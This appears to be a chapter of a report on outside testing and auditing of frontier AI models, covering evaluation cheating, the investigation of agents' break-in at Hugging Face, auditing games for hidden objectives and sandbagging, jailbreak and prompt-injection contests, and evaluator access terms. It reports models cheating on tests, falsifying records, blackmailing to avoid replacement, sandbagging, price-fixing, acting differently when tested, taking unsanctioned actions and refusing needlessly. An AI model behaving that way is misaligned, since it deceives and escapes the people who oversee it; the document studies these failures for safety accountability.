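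The last row of the table describes a fault that a developer fixed after outside testing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who work at AISI, ran the research-assistant test on four earlier models and found no confirmed sabotage but frequent refusals. They could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5. After AISI reported the refusals, Anthropic reproduced them and reduced the rate on its own test from about 60% to 14%. AISI measured a similar improvement. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to fix this fault, since customers dislike needless refusals.

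Anthropic later used the tests of Opus 4.6 in a formal argument about sabotage. According to METR's (2026) review of that argument, one of its claims is that Anthropic's assessment, which included external testing, found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. That wording is accurate, but Apollo's part of the external testing can't support the claim, because Apollo had said its work was no evidence either way.

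A third outsider, Andon Labs, found misconduct while measuring something else. In its simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it did not send. The prompt had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise profit. Anthropic responded by advising developers to be careful with such instructions.

### Cheating that spoils the measurement

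By summer 2026 cheating had become frequent enough to ruin some tests of ability. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness, and the answer depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheats:

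- counted as failures, they gave about 11 hours, with a likely range of 5 to 40
- left out, they gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400
- counted as successes, they gave more than 270 hours, beyond what the tasks can measure.

METR considered none of these figures robust. Because its own measurement had failed, it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

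METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had noticed incidents and OpenAI had told METR about them, so METR reasoned that anything worse would probably come to light too. A much better-behaved successor might worry METR more, because it could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This argument is sensible but limited. Eleven days after METR published it, OpenAI began the experiments that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part in the break-in over several days. Outsiders who stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 also found gaps in it.

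In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on cyber tests at least some of the time. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set limits. AISI counted any step outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, and used an AI monitor to search the records. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

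Asking the models about their behavior and reading their chains of thought were both poor ways to detect cheating. When AISI asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. METR's hopeful result with o3 a year earlier may therefore not hold for newer models.

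The monitor misses some cheats, so these rates are minimums. But a 14% rate on these tasks does not imply that a model cheats in 14% of office work. The tasks are hacking exercises, AISI's definition of cheating includes looking up a solution online, and some models may have thought they were within the rules. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score and knows of no successful cheat in its published results. Testers with an early checkpoint seldom have time for such a review.

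Models have also taken clearly unauthorised actions during testing. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper on the July incident in which AISI's agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in produced the fullest public account of outsiders examining a developer's records after an incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and could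 not see.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the planned remedies would work. It also excluded a later stage in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The public could therefore learn much more about the agents than about the company.

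The extra visits that extended the work to six days improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI's staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, after a draft of their report had listed what was missing, they received a much larger set chosen by a simpler rule, and they ended up with about 1,300 records. To check for gaps, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a run in the set. They concluded that they had records of the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

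The investigators also corrected mistakes by returning. They had thought one recurring label referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had published after the first visit, they would have relied on OpenAI's selection and repeated that error.

Most records lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves, though the investigators said its staff were forthcoming. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

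The records were too long for anyone to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the outlook of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by these agents but doubted they would have detected it.

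OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI's comments.

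METR acknowledged the pressure this created. It depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and redaction. Few testers have admitted this in print, and METR stands by its substantive claims. This is close to what one would expect of a tester worried about future access, who would keep the facts intact but be willing to negotiate the wording.

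A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators. OpenAI published its own report the same week, as Axios noted in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The outside team had not seen that report in advance or checked its claims.

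OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them more data when they asked. A full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days were enough to establish a reliable outline of events, but the term "independent investigation" may suggest something more thorough, like an air crash investigation.

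### How much an invented setting can prove

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. But Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead with the people in charge. The test shows that the model was capable of choosing blackmail, but the 84% rate doesn't indicate how often an office assistant would do so.

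Testers often reply that they care more about the comparison between models than about the rate itself. AISI made this argument about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acted to preserve itself 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1 in AISI's scenarios. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked on being tested about ten times as often, in 16.6% of cases against 1.6%, so either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. The same problem affects Anthropic's enlarged set of blackmail-like scenarios, where Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 prompts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's admission that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognizing a test.

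Tests in invented settings are still useful. Businesses do tell software agents to maximise profit and ignore everything else, so a model that deceives under such a prompt has a real fault, even if the company in the test is obviously made up. Such a failure gives the developer something specific to fix. It is much more useful than a clean result, which becomes even less useful as models get better at recognising tests.

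Several of the firmest findings came from tests of models' skills rather than from staged scenarios. METR was measuring o3's programming, Andon Labs business skill, and AISI and OpenAI hacking. In each case the model had a task, a score to earn and an improper way to earn it, and its actions left traces that testers could check without guessing whether it believed a scenario was real. Records of a developer's everyday use of its models should be better evidence still, because that work wasn't designed as a test. But outsiders can see those records only if the developer shares them, and METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that a conventional test before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring.

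## Controlled experiments on what testers can find

Case reports rarely show what testers missed. Experimenters can measure this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether testers who haven't been told what it is can find it. Other experimenters invite many people to attack the same target and count how often they succeed.

### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, run at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal this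 objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it.

This is what one would expect if deeper access helps testers find faults, but the sample is tiny. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access still had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The teams also had different members, and nobody can replay such a game after learning the answer.

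AI agents can play this game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave an AI investigator the same task, with tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both kinds of tool were very important to the agents' success, which supports the case for giving testers deeper access. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

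A larger experiment gave less encouraging results for deep access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models in several ways, partly to make them less likely to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because a developer given ten suspicions by a real tester would still have to work out which one to take seriously.

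With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI system write many varied inputs, raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easier group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

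The investigator also left one of the simpler tools unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Access therefore helps only if testers know how to use it and have time to learn. The investigator in this experiment was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might get more from the same tools.

Planting a fault in a model doesn't guarantee that there is much to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), a follow-up study, first checked whether 13 AuditBench models, smaller than those in the main experiment, showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven met both conditions. A new detection method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven. That is a good result for fine-tuning access, but the method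 hasn't been tested on the other six models, whose behaviour was weaker or less consistent.

### Telling faulty models from harmless ones

All of these games contained a fault to find. Real testers don't know whether there is one, so they also need to avoid flagging a harmless model as faulty. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at AISI, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which is named for models concealing what they can do. One group prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer.

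A second group had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. Its members could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they declared fit for release was sandbagging.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This brought their score to two out of five, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had flagged earlier.

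Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The testers ran out of time to try this method on every model and task. Later analysis suggested that the method would have exposed the second sandbagger.

The game doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the testers also had more time and experience in the second phase. It had only one team of testers, and the models' makers were deliberately trying to fool them. A fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. Even so, 240 person-hours is more than many outside testers get.

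Anthropic tried an easier version in January 2026 (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent probed all five. A researcher who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and classified every model correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this about 3% of the time.

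The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected plain evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Evidence could be lost in the same way in investigations like METR's at OpenAI, where AI agents had to do most of the reading.

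### Contests and bounties

Contests attract far more attackers than a developer could hire for a short engagement. Anthropic held two to test Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In the first, invited attackers could earn up to $15,000 for a report (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The second was a week-long public demo in February (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The following month, the security company Gray Swan and AISI began a contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results.

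| Contest | Participants | Effort | Result | Rewards |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak | $95,000 |
| Anthropic's public demo | 339 | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan and AISI's agent contest | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 successful attacks | $171,800 |

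In the invited bounty, attackers had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody got answers to all ten questions this way. But this version of the filters blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to release, so the result doesn't show how well a usable version would have resisted attacks.

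One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it, and didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair in a study of classifiers, although a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the bounty and demo results. If both systems were equally strong and attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there would still be about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. This is only a rough comparison because the contests used different questions.

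In the agent contest, participants broke all 22 models for every type of bad behaviour the organisers had chosen. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Such contests have become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of a successor contest between late 2025 and August 2026, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US institutes and several developers.

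### How rewards steer the search

Anthropic's invited attackers earned more for each extra question they got the model to answer, but nothing extra for getting more than half the detail in an answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some attackers reworded questions until they looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that gained marks through their length. Both tactics made sense under the rules, but the reports revealed more about the scoring than about the filters.

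Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Anthropic argues that an amateur needs reliable help with many steps, which is a good reason to value universal jailbreaks most. But an expert may need only one missing answer, and a headline result about universal jailbreaks doesn't measure that danger.

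*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later pushed attackers harder towards the same goal by raising the top reward to $35,000, paying extra for more detailed answers and cutting the reward for narrow attacks. If attackers then reported fewer narrow faults, readers couldn't tell whether the filters had improved or attackers had stopped reporting such faults because the reward was lower.

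The agent contest rewarded participants for the number and speed of their successful attacks, and for being first to break a model. Paying for volume encourages people to reuse whatever works, and many of the winning attacks were close copies that worked on several tasks and models. Prizes for a first break instead encourage them to attack models that no one has broken. The prize fund came to about $2.77 per successful attack, which is cheap, but many of those attacks exploited the same weaknesses.

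Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day of the public demo, and the first people to pass every level did so on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to continue, but three more days of practice could also explain the timing. None of these contests assigned different rewards to comparable groups, so the effect of rewards on what people look for can only be inferred.

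### People and automated attackers

Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for later comparisons. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models and collected nearly 39,000 attacks. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while most other kinds did not. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues opened up research on automated attacks by using a language model to attack DeepMind's chatbot. When they trained the attacking model harder to provoke offensive replies, it succeeded more often but its questions became more alike.

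Counting successful attacks isn't enough, so researchers also measure coverage (how many of the relevant kinds of harm a test reaches) and novelty (how much its attacks differ from known ones). A test that tries one familiar trick on every kind of harm can have wide coverage but no novelty. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures both, along with how often a fault can be reproduced and how many reported faults experts reject as false.

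Cost per finding is the easiest of these measures to misread, because many successful samples can come from the same fault. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports an automated system that attacks AI agents at a cost of no more than $0.10 per successful sample. At that price, 10,000 successes would cost up to $1,000. If they came from only 20 separate faults, finding each fault would cost up to $50, before paying people to sort and check the samples. The system's coverage kept growing as it generated more samples, so the new samples weren't all repeats.

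Even the success rate depends on what researchers count. In the agent contest, it was about 3.4% per attempt but 12.7% per session, because a session could include several attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns against comparing success rates without checking that they measure the same thing.

Test results also depend heavily on the quality of the automated attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a contest with over 500 participants, people broke every scenario, whereas a fixed set of known attacks broke none. A developer that tests only with known attacks can therefore get an excellent score for a weak defence.

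By July 2026 an automated attacker could beat people at some of this work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. On scenarios from a late-2025 contest, ordinary GPT-5.5, limited to a single attack, roughly matched the human contestants, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

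This is strong evidence that people no longer have a general advantage in finding an attack once someone has set the target. But the contest's designers had already chosen the scenarios and what counted as harm, and OpenAI had spent as much computing power on training GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of that kind. Few outside testers could match that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes manual work as still critical for discovering new kinds of attack, and in Anthropic's sabotage game, a person noticed evidence that an agent had buried.

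Combining human experts with automated tools may give the best results. Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty hunters made about 569,000 queries to one version of Anthropic's filters without finding a jailbreak that got full answers to all the questions. Experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the same version, so the number of attempts was a poor guide to how safe the system was.

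### Why a short test that finds nothing proves little

Suppose each attempt to break a model has a 0.001 chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. So the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

More than a third of such tests would miss the weakness. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After release, 100,000 attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes.

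The same uncertainty affects comparisons between safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious fault in about 198,000 attempts on their newest filters, against 13 in about 695,000 on the old ones. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 faults on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, so the new filters are probably stronger but the evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions by the time it tested the new filters.

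Real attempts are not independent. Testers often try many versions of one idea, and if the idea is bad, all of them fail. If the 1,000 attempts consist of 50 versions each of 20 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 2%. A report that lists 1,000 attempts without describing how varied they were could therefore greatly overstate how widely the testers searched.

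Learning has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that could see how its earlier attempts had gone. The one that learned succeeded more often in the same number of attempts, and its lead tended to grow as both made more. People also learn and tell each other what works, so an attacker may find in minutes a weakness that took someone else weeks to find.

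Anthropic's public demo shows that ending a test early can be misleading. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a five-day test, about as long as some outside testers got with Fable 5's safeguards, would have suggested that the system held. Four people then passed all eight levels in the last two days. If successes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been under 1%. The participants had evidently been making progress that the daily count of complete successes didn't show.

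### What nobody varied

These experiments varied the tools, the access, the kind of attacker and the difficulty of the fault, but not who paid the testers or who controlled publication. Developers or government institutes ran or sponsored most of them, and the testers had no reason to fear losing future work if they found the planted fault. In terms of the formula for audit quality, the experiments measured the chance of finding a fault but not the chance of reporting it.

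Researchers could fill this gap by giving the same faulty model to comparable teams, some paid by its developer and some by an independent fund, and letting the developer edit half of the reports. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors were selected and paid.

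## Agreements: what testers may see and publish

In those experiments, the testers risked nothing by reporting a fault. Real engagements start with an agreement about what testers may see and publish, and by the end of 2026 several testers had made their terms public. The terms are evidence of who holds power, because each side tends to make concessions where it needs the other more.

### METR's pilot with four developers

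In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four companies.

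METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes better terms than METR was used to. Some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its reports for approval, but this time the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Any of the companies could still protect itself by leaving the exercise without the public ever knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Such exits could skew the public record. Suppose ten companies take part, three get bad results, and two of those three leave. The public would see one bad result out of eight, or about 13%, when the true figure is 30%.

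A company could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR said that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, so readers can tell that METR still believed those conclusions, but not how much of the supporting evidence was left for them to check.

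METR says it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both its decision to offer a silent exit and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

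Any careful editor would cut a claim that was both weak and beside the point, so that part of METR's admission is less damaging than it sounds. It would be more worrying if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and its account doesn't make clear whether it did. Avoiding comparisons between companies probably harmed the public more, because if readers could see which company monitored its agents worst, that company would have a strong reason to improve. One commenter on METR's post wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

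METR's new freedom didn't extend to all its work. The public report came out in May, and in June METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had been fairly generous with access, supplying the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, raw chains of thought and updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire. But METR told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but communications staff protect the company's reputation, so their part in the approval is hard to justify on security grounds.

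The same tester therefore had quite different rights with the same developer within a few months. A tester's reputation for independence is a poor guide to how independent any one of its reports is, so readers need to know the terms of each engagement.

### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, developers began to promise outside testers much more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies called in September for "pacing the frontier" of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. The companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic made its pledge first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz.

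OpenAI had supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The pledges added access to information about how the company trains its models and uses them internally.

"Employee-like access" is a vague promise, though, because employees don't all have the same access. A new recruit in sales may see less than a good outside tester. Employees also can't normally publish what they learn at work, so a tester with the same rights could see everything and still be unable to tell the public about it. A promise of access therefore does little for the public without a separate promise about publication.

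The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September tried to fill in these details. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executives of Transluce and FAR.AI, and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum lists five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
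2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements, both with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
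4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The fifth condition specifies which employees "employee-like" refers to. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because the protections the signatories mention, from lawsuits and loss of funding, would not stop a developer from quietly declining to invite an evaluator back.

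The signatories wanted developers and others to standardise and enforce terms like these, citing the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example. They listed METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This should make engagements easier to compare, but a tester can adopt the standard and still have weak rights. For example, METR's adoption, as listed in the letter, was the spring pilot, which had silent exits and unmarked redactions.

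OpenAI published its own terms on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the document lists four areas for assessment and seven principles. Developers would get time before publication to fix the problems assessors find, and could request redactions.

OpenAI wants much of the work to focus on safety claims and safety cases. A safety claim is a specific, testable statement about a model, with the conditions it covers and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or getting around restrictions. OpenAI also wants assessors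 with grey-box access to attack its safeguards and to test how agents interact with access controls under realistic conditions.

This answers part of Cotra's complaint that companies make no standardised claims an outsider could confirm or refute. Apollo Research proposes a similar design, in which evaluators verify or falsify the developer's claims. But whoever writes the claims largely decides what the evaluators examine. If a company claims only that its monitors catch 95% of one kind of misconduct, an evaluator can confirm the figure without asking about agents the monitors don't cover. Evaluators therefore need the right to point out missing claims as well as false ones.

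### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement give some of the details.

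The table compares the main terms. Dashes mark missing details.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six people | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); later, probably its monitoring | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Monitoring and debugging training by examining models' internals |
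| Staff approval | — | — | OpenAI must approve each person | — |
| Payment | Usual policy is a market-rate fee that doesn't depend on results | Usual policy is to take no money from AI companies | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Talks with employees | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | May ask to add employees to the approved list | May ask to add employees to the approved list | May ask to add employees to the approved list |
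| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Appeal | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | OpenAI's dispute process |
| Right to describe limits | Yes | — | Yes, including requests that OpenAI refused | — |

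The four assessors have different relationships with OpenAI. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal could show that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that recently discussed a sale with OpenAI is still an awkward choice as an independent assessor.

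Apollo's fee policy predates the pilot. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them. Transluce avoids a conflict of interest over fees in this pilot by taking no payment, though it still relies on OpenAI for computing and office space.

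Transluce's terms are the most fully public, and their limit on publishing is the most striking restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. The public knows least about the internal models, one of which took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce noticed a warning sign in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Someone with authority could then act on the warning, but the public wouldn't hear of it from Transluce.

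An unusual rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't confirm it from the logs, Apollo may tell readers only that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and how this limits the conclusions.

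The rule has a fair rationale, since employees can be wrong and visitors can misunderstand what they learn, as the Hugging Face investigators did at first. But it also lets OpenAI replace an embarrassing fact with a milder note about a refusal. Readers wouldn't know whether the note concerned a week without monitoring or a minor disagreement over dates.

Three of Transluce's leaders had signed the Forum's letter two months earlier, so comparing the letter with their agreement gives some idea of their bargaining power. Transluce got several things the letter asked for. It has editorial control, apart from the restrictions on what it may publish, and it can raise concerns directly with the board committee and tell readers which access requests OpenAI refused. It got much less of the access the letter asked for. Transluce says its position is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like"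 access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request.

The redaction terms are also broader than the letter would allow. "Other non-public information" could cover nearly everything an embedded tester learns. OpenAI can only request redactions, and Transluce can dispute them. But every stage of the appeal is inside OpenAI or its foundation, so no one outside the organisation decides what is published, although the committee is meant to be independent of management.

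### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also criticised the programme.

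OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

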